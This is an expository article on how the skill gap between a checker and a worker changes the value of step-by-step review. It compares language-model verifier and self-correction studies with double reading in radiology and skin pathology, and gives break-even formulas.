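# How the skill gap between checker and worker changes the value of step-by-step review

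## Step review and how a skill gap is measured

In step review, a checker judges each step a worker took, rather than only the result, as in outcome review. A mathematics teacher who marks the working as well as the answer is doing step review, as is a language model that checks another model's reasoning line by line. The check takes time, and the checker may miss a mistake or object to a correct step. How often either error happens depends partly on the checker's skill relative to the worker's. Researchers in medicine and machine learning have studied pairs of unequal skill.

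Suppose a worker has to add 16/64 and 1/2 and give the sum as a decimal:

1. One half is 2/4.
2. In 16/64 a 6 stands above the line and another below it, so the sixes cancel and leave 1/4.
3. 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4.
4. As a decimal, 3/4 is 0.75.

A checker who reviews the outcome passes the work because 0.75 matches the answer key. A checker who reviews the steps stops at step 2, because cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction and gives the right value for 16/64 only by luck. With 36/64 in place of 16/64, the same procedure gives 1.25, while the true sum is 1.0625. The outcome reviewer then knows that the answer is wrong but cannot tell the worker where the mistake is.

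Checkers also need a rule for marking the steps that follow a mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which people with mathematical training marked 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. They counted any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, so steps 3 and 4 of the sum would fail too. In other tests, checkers only have to find the first wrong step. Work can look much better when it is marked by step than by whole solution. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models that wrote the solutions, got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

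Lucky answers like 0.75 can be common. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step in 437 pieces of model reasoning about a given text. A step failed if it contradicted the text or claimed something the text did not support. Of the pieces with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The share in ordinary work may well differ, because the researchers had picked pieces on which several model judges disagreed.

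### Skill at doing and skill at checking

The worker does the task, and the checker reviews the work. Either can be a person or a model. The skill gap is the difference in how well each would do the task alone. It is positive when the checker is better and negative when the worker is.

The skill gap between a checker and a worker is easy to measure when both are language models, because they can attempt the same problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to every problem from each of 15 models. They measured a model's skill by its pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct, whether it served as worker or checker. A checker that solves 80% of the problems alone is 20 percentage points ahead of a worker that solves 60%. But a checker with a much higher overall pass rate may still never solve the particular problem whose solution it has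 to judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures skill differently, using games in which one model tries to get something past another. Each model has two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess: one as overseer and one as the overseen. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then related both ratings to a rating of general ability. In their model, each game rating is flat at first, then rises with general ability, then goes flat again. On the flat stretches, extra general ability doesn't change the game rating. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more capable at other things. A gap on a general leaderboard is therefore only a rough guide to the gap on a particular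 task.

Pass rates measure how well a worker solves problems, so measuring how well a checker checks requires work that has already been marked, some of it right and some wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave each checker eight answers per problem, four right and four wrong where they had enough of each. The catch rate is the share of wrong steps or answers that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that it flags. Neither rate is much use alone, since a checker that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. Pandit and colleagues combine them in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong work flagged and the share of right work accepted, which is zero for a checker that accepts everything.

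A model's pass rate may not be a reliable guide to its catch rate. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some were impossible because, for instance, the stated load was greater than the load at which the beam collapses. Anthropic's Opus 5 solved all 20 valid beam problems and calculated the physical limits precisely in ten separate tests, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams and reported the other 19 as solved. When asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, on new designs, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one without a false alarm.

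OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna made the opposite error. It solved 2 of the 20 valid beams and rejected 19 of the 20 impossible ones, but it also flagged 18 of the 38 valid problems, so its high rejection rate does not show that it checks well. The experiment put the flaws in the questions, and no model reviewed another's work, so the figures do not predict how Opus 5 would do as a checker. They do show that a model's ability to calculate can differ from its ability to reject impossible problems, and the wording of the request evidently matters too.

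The published names for these rates are easy to confuse because "positive" refers to a correct solution in the verifier papers but to suspected disease on an image in radiology. A "false positive" in the verifier papers is a wrong solution that the checker accepted, while in radiology it is a healthy patient whom the reader of the image called ill.

| What the checker does | Verifier papers | Second reading in radiology | Plain name |
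|---|---|---|---|
| Flags wrong work | True negative | Contradicts a mistaken report, by finding a missed lesion or dismissing one that is not there | Catch |
| Flags right work | False negative | Contradicts a correct report | False alarm |
| Accepts wrong work | False positive | Repeats the first reader's mistake | Missed error |
| Accepts right work | True positive | Agrees with a correct report | Correct acceptance |

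Radiologists usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a reader calls negative. Both measure how well one reader judges patients, which is skill at doing the work. A second reader's sensitivity and specificity are catch rates only when they are calculated on the cases that the first reader got wrong. For example, the second reader's sensitivity among diseased patients whom the first reader called healthy is the catch rate for missed disease.

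### What follows a verdict

A checker's verdict affects the result only when someone acts on it, for example by having the worker start again after a rejection. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) let a model retry up to ten times until the checker accepted an answer, and kept the last attempt if none passed. They measure the benefit of retrying as verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the worker's own accuracy.

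The checker can also overwrite the faulty part. A specialist does this when correcting a trainee's report, and the method in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) does it for language models, finding and revising wrong steps one after another. Two doctors who disagree may escalate the case to a third. Developers of language models can also use the verdicts as a training signal, so that the check changes the worker's future work as well. The harm from a false alarm varies considerably between these responses. Retrying wastes an attempt, but a checker who overwrites may replace a right step with a wrong one.

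### Double reading in medicine

In double reading, two clinicians interpret the same image or specimen. The practice grew out of the mass X-ray surveys for tuberculosis of the 1940s. In *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (Public Health Reports, 1947), Francis Weber, head of the American government's tuberculosis control division, passed on a suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film independently until someone found out why readers varied so much.

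In the same issue, the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy analysed the readings of five experts who had each examined chest films of some 1,200 people at a veterans' institution. On the standard large film, one reader picked out 56 people with signs suggestive of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. A reader had also missed, on his first reading, 22% of the films that he called positive two or three months later. Since all five were experts, the argument for a second reading depended on equally skilled readers making different mistakes rather than on a skill gap.

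Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, sort double reading into three forms:

- A peer with the same degree of specialisation reads the images again. The skill gap is close to zero.
- A sub-specialist reads them again, as when a neuroradiologist goes over a head scan that a general radiologist has reported. The gap should be positive.
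- A specialist checks the report of a trainee. The gap is positive and usually wide.

Their review leaves out trainees' reports because they regard the value of checking them as "hardly debatable". They may be right, but they have assumed the value of checking across one of the widest skill gaps in medicine without measuring it.

Within each form, the second reader may know the first verdict (a sighted reading) or not (a blinded one). A blinded reader does the whole job from scratch, and the check is a comparison of the two reports. When the reports conflict, the readers may talk until they agree, or a third reader may arbitrate. Some screening programmes instead follow up every patient who either reader suspects has the disease. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) studied blinded reading by people with unequal training. Two radiographers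 read each of 106,093 mammograms, and then two radiologists read it, at first without knowing the radiographers' opinion.

Double reading is still used for chest X-rays, which were once read for tuberculosis and now have lung cancer among their targets. In the Japanese programme studied in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), two physicians, at least one of them an expert, read each of 320,329 examinations.

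Medical studies seldom measure the skill gap directly. Most infer it from job titles and training, which are weaker evidence than a pass rate. Geijer and Geijer include a study of 485,661 chest radiographs in which chest specialists and other radiologists misdiagnosed at the same overall rate, although the other radiologists made more of the seemingly obvious mistakes.

### Generators, verifiers and process reward models

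Machine-learning papers call the worker a generator or solver and the checker a verifier. In the simplest arrangement, the verifier is an ordinary language model that receives a problem with a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Lu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both paired many models this way and let models serve in both roles, so their data include weak checkers of strong workers. Medicine provides little evidence on such pairings, because in the set-ups that Geijer and Geijer list, no less-trained doctor reads after a better-trained one.

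A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the approach prominent by comparing feedback on final results with feedback on each step, the latter based on about 800,000 human labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use such models both to train workers and to choose among finished solutions, on mathematics and on the longer tasks of AI agents. A discriminative process reward model returns only a score for each step, while a generative one writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps.

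Because human labels are expensive, many developers judge a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Fan and colleagues object that a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. Cancelling the sixes, for example, is a wrong step, but it leaves the correct value, 1/4, so this method would pass it. They instead have a model label the steps but reward it only for judging the final answer correctly. Their best version scores 85.2 at finding the first wrong step on a standard test, against 56.5 for a model trained on the 2023 human labels.

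A skill gap is hard to measure when the checker is a process reward model. A discriminative process reward model produces scores but no solutions, so it has no pass rate to compare with the worker's. At most, one can compare the worker with the language model that the reward model was built from.

### How far the two literatures compare

A radiologist's reading is one step in a patient's care, which runs from the decision to take an image to the treatment. A second reading therefore reviews one step of that care, but for the reading itself it is closer to outcome review, since the second reader usually judges the report and not each stage of the reasoning behind it. The other steps in care can also keep a mistake from affecting the patient. In a study of 512 trauma scans that Geijer and Geijer cite, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the original reports, and the disagreement changed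 the care of 2.3% of the patients.

Many verifier studies have the opposite limitation because they judge whole solutions. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key, so they would record a false alarm if a checker rejected the fraction sum because of step 2. Applying their catch rates and false-alarm rates to step review requires inference, whereas Pandit and colleagues and Pham and colleagues used human labels on single steps.

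Medicine often has no answer key. Yerushalmy had 20 readings of each person, from five readers and four kinds of film. He counted a person as positive if at least 11 of those readings were positive, which gave 62 people, so he measured the readers against a standard they had helped set. Some later studies have an independent standard such as endoscopy, but many others report only how often two readers disagreed, a figure that counts catches and false alarms together.

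## When a check gains more than it costs

A false alarm does the most damage when the checker rewrites whatever it flags. Suppose a worker gets a share e of the steps wrong, and the checker has a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f. Let r be the chance that rewriting a wrong step puts it right, and h the chance that rewriting a right step spoils it. Out of all the steps, the checker then repairs e·c·r and spoils (1 − e)·f·h, so the net benefit per step is

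e·c·r − (1 − e)·f·h

Review breaks even when the worker's error rate e satisfies e/(1 − e) = f·h/(c·r), and it helps when e is higher. The table shows the results for a checker with c = 0.6, f = 0.1, r = 0.8 and h = 0.5.

| Per 100 steps | Worker gets 20% wrong | Worker gets 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 12 | 1.2 |
| Wrong steps put right | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| Right steps flagged | 8 | 9.8 |
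| Right steps spoiled | 4 | 4.9 |
| Net change in right steps | +5.6 | −3.9 |

The checker is the same in both columns. As the worker improves, the checker has fewer mistakes to repair and more right steps to spoil. Once the worker's error rate falls below about 9.4%, review does more harm than good. Even if the checker caught and repaired every mistake the better worker made, it would add only 2 right steps per 100 and still spoil 4.9. With its current catch and rewrite rates, it would help that worker only if its false-alarm rate fell below about 2%.

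The skill gap affects r and h most directly, because rewriting a step means doing the task. If a rewrite were a fresh attempt, r would be the checker's pass rate and h would be its error rate. An r of 0.8 would then mean an h of 0.2, and break-even would fall to 4%. The example uses an h of 0.5 because a checker who flags a right step has probably misunderstood it, and is then more likely than usual to rewrite it badly.

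In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) states the same balance for whole answers, combining c·r into one correction rate and f·h into one corruption rate. Marking the same answers before and after the review gives both rates. The correction rate must be at least 3 times the corruption rate for a worker who is right 75% of the time, and at least 19 times for one who is right 95% of the time.

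In one of Reitich's experiments, two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again when shown the other's worked solutions. Mistral, the weaker model, rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because, after seeing Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones. The prompt did not ask either model to look for mistakes, so this was closer to advice than to review. Mistral with help scored only 1.4 points above Llama 3.2 working alone, so someone with access to both models could have had nearly all of Mistral's gain by giving the problems to Llama 3.2.

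The same condition applies when a model reviews its own work, where the skill gap is zero. Reitich revisits a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 right to 183. It must have spoiled at least eight right answers, and as many as 17 if it also fixed all nine that were wrong at the start. When the experimenters let it revise only the wrong answers, which sets f to zero, it fixed four and spoiled none.

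Repeated self-review helps some newer models and hurts others. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* derives the same break-even rule and reports that repeated self-review raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. Liu and Meng also changed GPT-4o-mini's prompt to require the model to verify an answer before revising it. The share of right answers it spoiled fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. The gain was tiny because the new prompt stopped the model from spoiling right answers without making it much better at fixing wrong ones.

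Repeated review is subject to the same limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the rates stay fixed, each round moves accuracy closer to c·r/(c·r + f·h), whatever the starting accuracy. For the checker in the table, that value is 90.6%, which is 100% minus the break-even error rate. The weaker worker's accuracy rises from 80% to 85.6% after one round and 88.2% after two, while the better worker's falls from 98% to 94.1% and then 92.2%. The researchers compared such curves with five rounds of self-review by eight models, also on whole answers, and found a close fit.

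### The checker's time

Checking takes time even when the checker flags nothing. Let k be the value of the time spent checking one step, measured in right steps, so that k = 0.01 means the time spent on 100 checks is worth one extra right step. Review is then worthwhile only if the net benefit per step is greater than k, and the break-even error rate becomes (f·h + k)/(c·r + f·h). With k = 0.01, this rate rises from 9.4% to 11.3% in the example.

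A faster check can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) describes a pipeline that discards some programs with a quick filter and ranks the rest with a trained scoring model. It handled 11.64 times as many programs as the full test suite in the same time, with 8.26% lower accuracy. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a prototype but too great for a payment system.

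A reviewer can also keep both checks and decide at each step which to use. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that if the cheap check gives a reliable probability that the work is right, the best policy needs only two thresholds. For example, if passing a wrong step is as bad as running ten expensive checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running four, the best policy is to accept above 90%, reject below 25% and use the expensive check in between. The cheap check has to be decisive as well as reliable. If it gives every step the same average probability, it may be perfectly calibrated and still save nothing. In tests on whole mathematics answers and on single steps of a puzzle, their algorithm based on this idea came close to the accuracy of always using the expensive check, while using it considerably less often.

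### Rejecting and retrying

If the worker retries rejected work, a false alarm costs only an attempt. The benefit is the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Of all attempts, a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and accepted, and a share e(1 − c) is wrong and accepted. Call their sum s, the share of attempts that the checker accepts. The accuracy of accepted work is (1 − e)(1 − f)/s, and subtracting the worker's own accuracy, 1 − e, leaves

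verifier gain = e(1 − e)(c − f)/s

The gain is positive whenever c is greater than f, meaning the checker is more likely to flag wrong work than right work. Unlike the condition for overwriting, this one does not depend on how good the worker is.

If the checker in the table reviews 100 attempts by a worker who is right 80% of the time, it passes 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted work is right. For a worker who is right 98% of the time, it passes 88.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones, so 99.1% of the accepted work is right. Retrying therefore raises the better worker's accuracy by 1.1 points, whereas overwriting lowered it by 3.9. However, the checker makes about 100 checks for every error it removes from the better worker's output, compared with about 12 for the weaker worker's.

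These figures assume that the worker can keep retrying until something passes. If running out of attempts counts as failure, the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is the accuracy of accepted work multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). With a single attempt, the 80% worker drops to 72%, because the checker rejects some right answers and nothing replaces them. With two attempts, it reaches 86.4%. The 98% worker needs three attempts for the check to improve its accuracy, because two leave it at 97.9%.

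Iyengar found this loss in real data too. On a benchmark of software bugs from real projects, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of them on its first attempt. When a model filtered the patches and the agent had no second try, that fell to 25.1%. Keeping the last attempt, as Lu and colleagues did, avoids the loss.

The derivation also assumes that retries are independent, so that a worker who is right 80% of the time has the same 80% chance on every attempt at every problem. At the opposite extreme, a worker always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The formula, applied to this worker's pooled rates, predicts that accuracy will rise from 50% to 69%. Accuracy actually stays at 50%, because the worker eventually gets a right answer accepted on each easy problem and a wrong one accepted on each hard problem.

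Real workers fall between these extremes. Llama 3 8B, an older open model, was right in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If its attempts at each problem were independent with that same success rate, it would have a 96% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

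In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write up to 200 programs per task, stopping when one passed a short set of tests. They then ran a much longer set to see which programs worked. Among the programs that passed the short set, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were finished early and the hard ones remained. When they counted a wrong program as four times as bad as a right one was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free.

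Extra attempts also can't raise a worker's accuracy above that of its accepted work. With the checker in the example, the 80% worker can reach at most 90%, so a stronger worker who is right 95% of the time without a checker will always be more accurate.

Lu and colleagues tested how well verifier gain predicts real improvement by pairing 12 models as workers with the same 12 as checkers. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was considerably stronger with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three. A correlation can be high even if every predicted gain is too large, so the result supports using verifier gain to choose between checkers more than to forecast how much one will add.

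### Many steps in a row

Even a small false-alarm rate adds up over many steps. A checker that flags 5% of correct steps has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of flagging at least one step in a flawless 20-step solution. The worker loses all of those flagged solutions if one flag sends the whole solution back, but writes only about one extra step per flawless solution if just the flagged step goes back.

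Errors compound in the same way. A worker who gets 2% of steps wrong has only a 36% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right. Now let the checker from the earlier example review each step as the worker writes it. If it sends flagged steps back until one passes, 99.1% of steps are right and the chance of a flawless solution rises to 64%. If it overwrites them, 94.1% are right and the chance falls to 5%. A difference that looked modest on a single step decides whether long work succeeds at all. (Both figures take the steps as independent, which is no safer here than it was for retries.)

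Reviewing early also saves work. If the checker instead judges all 50 steps together at the end, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, only 56% of the solutions it accepts are flawless. The worker also writes an average of 86 steps for each accepted solution, compared with 56 under step review. However, step review requires about 56 verdicts for each accepted solution, while final review requires fewer than two. Step review saves even more work if later steps build on earlier ones, because a mistake at step 10 that the checker finds only at step 50 may leave 40 steps to redo.

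Redoing only the flagged step may not be enough, because the problem can start before the visible mistake. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports an experiment with a small language model that had made a mistake at a known point. When the model resumed just before the mistake, it completed 33% of the texts correctly. When it first deleted the last eight tokens (the units a language model writes one at a time), it completed 79% correctly. Going back also helps protect against the checker's own errors. When a step checker guides a model as it writes, small errors by the checker can grow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves, for one mathematical model of an imperfect checker, that occasionally erasing and rewriting can limit this growth.

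### Rates that change with the worker

These calculations all assume that the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every worker, which is convenient but false. Iyengar found that when 17 models wrote programs for the same fixed tests, 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. If the catch rate in the overwriting example fell from 60% to 40% as the worker improved, break-even would rise from 9.4% to 13.5%, so the review would become harmful sooner.

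Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more "false positives", which seems to contradict Iyengar's result. Both findings can be true because Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, while Iyengar counted passes as a share of the wrong programs. Suppose a weak worker gets 10% of programs right and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, while a strong worker gets 90% right and 31% of its wrong ones pass. If every right program passes, 12% of the weak worker's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong worker's. The tests catch a smaller share of the strong worker's mistakes, but the strong worker makes so few that its accepted work is still better.

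When the checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, adjusting the pass mark can remove some of this drift. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 let through more of the larger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each worker so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did, about what chance would give. The checker should therefore be measured again whenever the worker changes.

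The chance of repair also varies, and it doesn't simply follow the catch rate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its own errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to correct. If this is correct, r falls as the worker improves, and break-even moves up again.

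What the checker can see matters at least as much as which model it is. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) measured how often a model damaged an error-free transcript of speech, which is f·h for a whole draft. Models that corrected their own transcripts from the text alone damaged 13% to 32% of the error-free drafts, depending on the recordings. When they also had the audio, they damaged 1% to 3%. Some of these percentages rest on few drafts, but the gap is wide. Extra material can also increase the damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 working programs, and it broke 28 of them without notes and 100 when it also had notes written by Mistral.

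Correction and corruption rates also depend on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-review spoiled at most 2.1% of right answers on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check, and up to 13.25% on two harder benchmarks. An average over mixed tasks can therefore mislead. Reitich estimated both rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on sets containing only one level. The predictions missed by 7.1 points on average when they used rates pooled across levels, and by 3.8 when they used separate rates for each level.

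The benefit formula also assumes that a mistake stays in the work unless the checker catches it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed single errors by AI agents using websites and office software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 without help, often within a few steps. If half of the caught errors would have come right anyway, the checker in the first example leaves 80 of every 100 right where 50 would have been, so each catch gains much less. Break-even rises to about 22%, and review is no longer worthwhile even for the worker who gets 20% wrong. If the worker also recovers from half of the steps that the checker spoils, break-even is about 12%. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, from the task and the last few steps, whether an agent will recover from an error, so that a checker can wait when recovery is likely and step in early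 when it is not.

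## Expert second readers in medicine

Most medical studies of second readings report only a discrepancy rate, the share of cases in which the two readers differ. In the notation of the previous section, this is e·c + (1 − e)·f. A more expert second reader should catch more mistakes and raise fewer false alarms, so greater expertise can increase or decrease the discrepancy rate.

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 radiology studies, in which the rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They could not pool the studies because each defined a significant discrepancy too differently. When the second reader was a peer, the larger studies found low rates, such as 4.4% of 11,094 examinations in six departments and 2% of 1,000 neuroradiology cases at one institution. Sub-specialists usually changed more. At a children's hospital, for example, paediatric radiologists had major disagreements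 with 22% of 773 reports on referred patients.

Part of that difference probably comes from the patients. Referral hospitals see complicated disease and cancers whose stage decides the treatment. First readers are likely to make more mistakes on such cases, so even a peer would find more to correct. A fair test of expertise needs second readers of different skill to check similar work.

### Specialists and non-specialists on similar scans

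One study in the review comes close to such a test. Radiologists without the relevant sub-specialty first read 1,303 after-hours CT scans of the body, and members of the hospital's abdominal imaging division then read them again. Primary members of the division, who were more specialised, reported major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 scans, compared with 2.0% of 561 for secondary members. It is unclear from these figures how many of the extra discrepancies were real errors in the first reading.

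In two Norwegian studies by Lauritzen and colleagues, the first reader's expertise varied as well as the second's. In 1,071 abdominal CT scans, the second reading led to clinically important changes in 14% of reports. Such changes were less common when an abdominal radiologist had read first and more common when one read second. Both patterns are what we would expect from a skill gap, since a better worker leaves fewer mistakes and a better checker finds more of them. In 1,023 chest scans, the figure was 9%, and chest radiologists again made more of the important changes than other consultants did. The first readers chose which scans to send for a second reading and probably sent the ones they were unsure about, so these percentages are a poor guide to routine work.

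On emergency head CT, expert re-reading found almost nothing. Neuroradiologists went over 1,081 scans and reported four clinically significant errors, or 0.4%, and ten insignificant ones. That is about 270 expert readings for each significant error. In another study in the review, neuroradiologists who gave second opinions on 506 CT and MRI scans reported major discrepancies in 13%. The second readers had the same specialty in both studies, yet the rates differ about thirtyfold, so the type of case and the quality of the first report can matter far more than the checker's expertise. (A second reader who has seen the first report may also drift towards it, which would lower the rate too.)

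### Whether the second reader was right

Geijer and Geijer warn that in the studies of sub-specialists, the second reader was generally also the reference standard, so every change counted as a correction even if the first reader had been right. Two of these studies compared some of the readings with a final diagnosis. In those cases, the second reading was more accurate than the first 84% of the time in a study of 4,534 neuroradiology examinations, and 90% of the time at the children's hospital. The first report was therefore better in at most 16% and 10% of them, respectively.

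These figures are the closest in the review to the previous section's correction and corruption rates. The neuroradiologists reported clinically important differences in 7.7% of examinations. If the 84% applied to all of them, second readings would have improved about 6.5 reports in every 100 and worsened at most 1.2. The same calculation for the children's hospital gives about 20 improved and at most 2 worsened. Both results favour letting the specialist overrule the first reader, but patients who reach a firm final diagnosis may differ from the rest.

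When a second reader finds a cancer that the first reader missed, a biopsy can confirm it. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study by Whorms and colleagues in which specialists re-read breast images from other hospitals. The specialists disagreed with 16% of the reports, and these disagreements changed the management of 7% of all cases and revealed further cancers in 4%.

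Experts also miss things. In a French study of 177 accident victims, a second reader who did not know the first result found 157 overlooked injuries in 85 patients but missed injuries in 14 patients. In an American study of 398 abdominal examinations from other hospitals, 12.5% of the first reports and 2% of the specialist's reports had discrepancies of medium or high clinical impact.

Four of the studies checked readings of barium X-rays against an independent standard, endoscopy, in which a doctor looks directly at the bowel. Geijer and Geijer classify all four as second readings by peers.

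| Examination | Cases | Sensitivity, single → double reading | Specificity, single → double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bowel, double contrast | 60 | 68% → 82% | 96% → 91% |
| Large bowel, single and double contrast | 994 | 76% → 76% | 91% → 86% |
| Small bowel, known Crohn's disease | 55 | 66% → 68% | 82% → 91% |
| Small bowel, suspected Crohn's disease | 120 | 65% → 81% | 90% → 94% |

In the two large-bowel studies, double reading lowered specificity by five points, and in the larger study it did not raise sensitivity. In the two small-bowel studies, gastrointestinal radiologists re-read an ordinary clinical report, and both sensitivity and specificity rose. Those pairs may have had a positive skill gap despite the label, which would explain the better result. But the samples are small, and Geijer and Geijer consider the improvement in one of these studies negligible and the method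 of the other unclear.

Second readings also take expert time. Norwegian hospitals double-read about a third of their examinations, which took an estimated 20–25% of all working hours in the institutions concerned. Geijer and Geijer conclude that it might be more efficient for sub-specialists to do the first reading than to check someone else's.

### Generalists and specialists reading skin biopsies

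A simulation with skin biopsies tested that suggestion by comparing experts alone, generalists alone and mixtures of the two on the same slides. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used readings of 240 moles and melanomas by 113 general pathologists and 74 dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in skin pathology. Each pathologist read 48 lesions, with one slide per lesion, without knowing the others' diagnoses. They sorted the lesions into five classes of increasing severity, with treatment ranging from none to wide surgery.

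The researchers then used a computer to combine the readings in every possible group of three, more than 11 million groups. If the first two pathologists chose the same class, that was the diagnosis. If they differed, a third reading was added, and the diagnosis was the majority choice, or the middle of the three classes if all three differed. A diagnosis counted as wrong if it differed from the consensus of three experienced pathologists. The letters in the table show the first, second and, if needed, third reader, with G for a general pathologist and D for a dermatopathologist.

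| Lesion, by consensus diagnosis | G alone | G, G, G | G, G, D | G, D, D | D alone | D, D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: benign or mildly abnormal mole | 6.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 79.3% | 78.0% | 74.2% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 67.1% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 41.8% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 66.2% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 43.5% | 38.5% |
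| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 29.4% | 27.1% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| All lesions | 52.8% | 50.1% | 46.0% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 36.7% |

Review by equally skilled colleagues lowers a general pathologist's error rate by 2.7 points, and review by dermatopathologists lowers it by 12.1. But the resulting error rate of 40.7% is no better than the 40.5% of one dermatopathologist working alone. A laboratory with access to dermatopathologists could get the same accuracy by giving them the slides to begin with, as with Llama 3.2 and Mistral in Reitich's experiment. Adding a second and third dermatopathologist lowers the error rate further.

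Piepkorn and colleagues did not simulate a general pathologist as second reader to a dermatopathologist, but the error rate can be worked out from their rule, which takes the majority or middle of three independent readings regardless of order. If another dermatopathologist settles disagreements, the error rate is again 40.7%, so the less expert second reader adds nothing. If a general pathologist settles them, the error rate is 46.0%, which is 5.5 points higher than for the first dermatopathologist alone.

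Dermatopathologists did worse than general pathologists on harmless moles, putting 9.7% of them in too severe a class when working alone, compared with 6.5% for general pathologists. Using three general pathologists gave the lowest rate. The researchers deliberately included few harmless moles, although these make up most of ordinary practice. They cite an estimate that only about 15% of biopsied lesions fall in the range where pathologists agree poorly, roughly classes II to IV. In a workload of 85% harmless moles and 5% from each of those three classes, the table's rates would give 16.2% errors for a general pathologist alone and 16.3% for a dermatopathologist alone. This calculation is rough because it relies on about two dozen harmless moles and leaves out thick melanomas. It also counts an unnecessary excision and a missed melanoma as equally bad, though a missed melanoma is worse for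 the patient. Even so, a checker can be better than the worker at hard cases but worse at easy ones, so a single figure for the skill gap depends on the mix of cases.

Getting a second opinion on every slide, whatever the readers' training, halved the share of lesions placed in too severe a class, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The share placed in too mild a class was almost unchanged, at 41.6% before and 41.7% after. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from reader to reader, but it can't correct a slide that most readers misjudge in the same direction.

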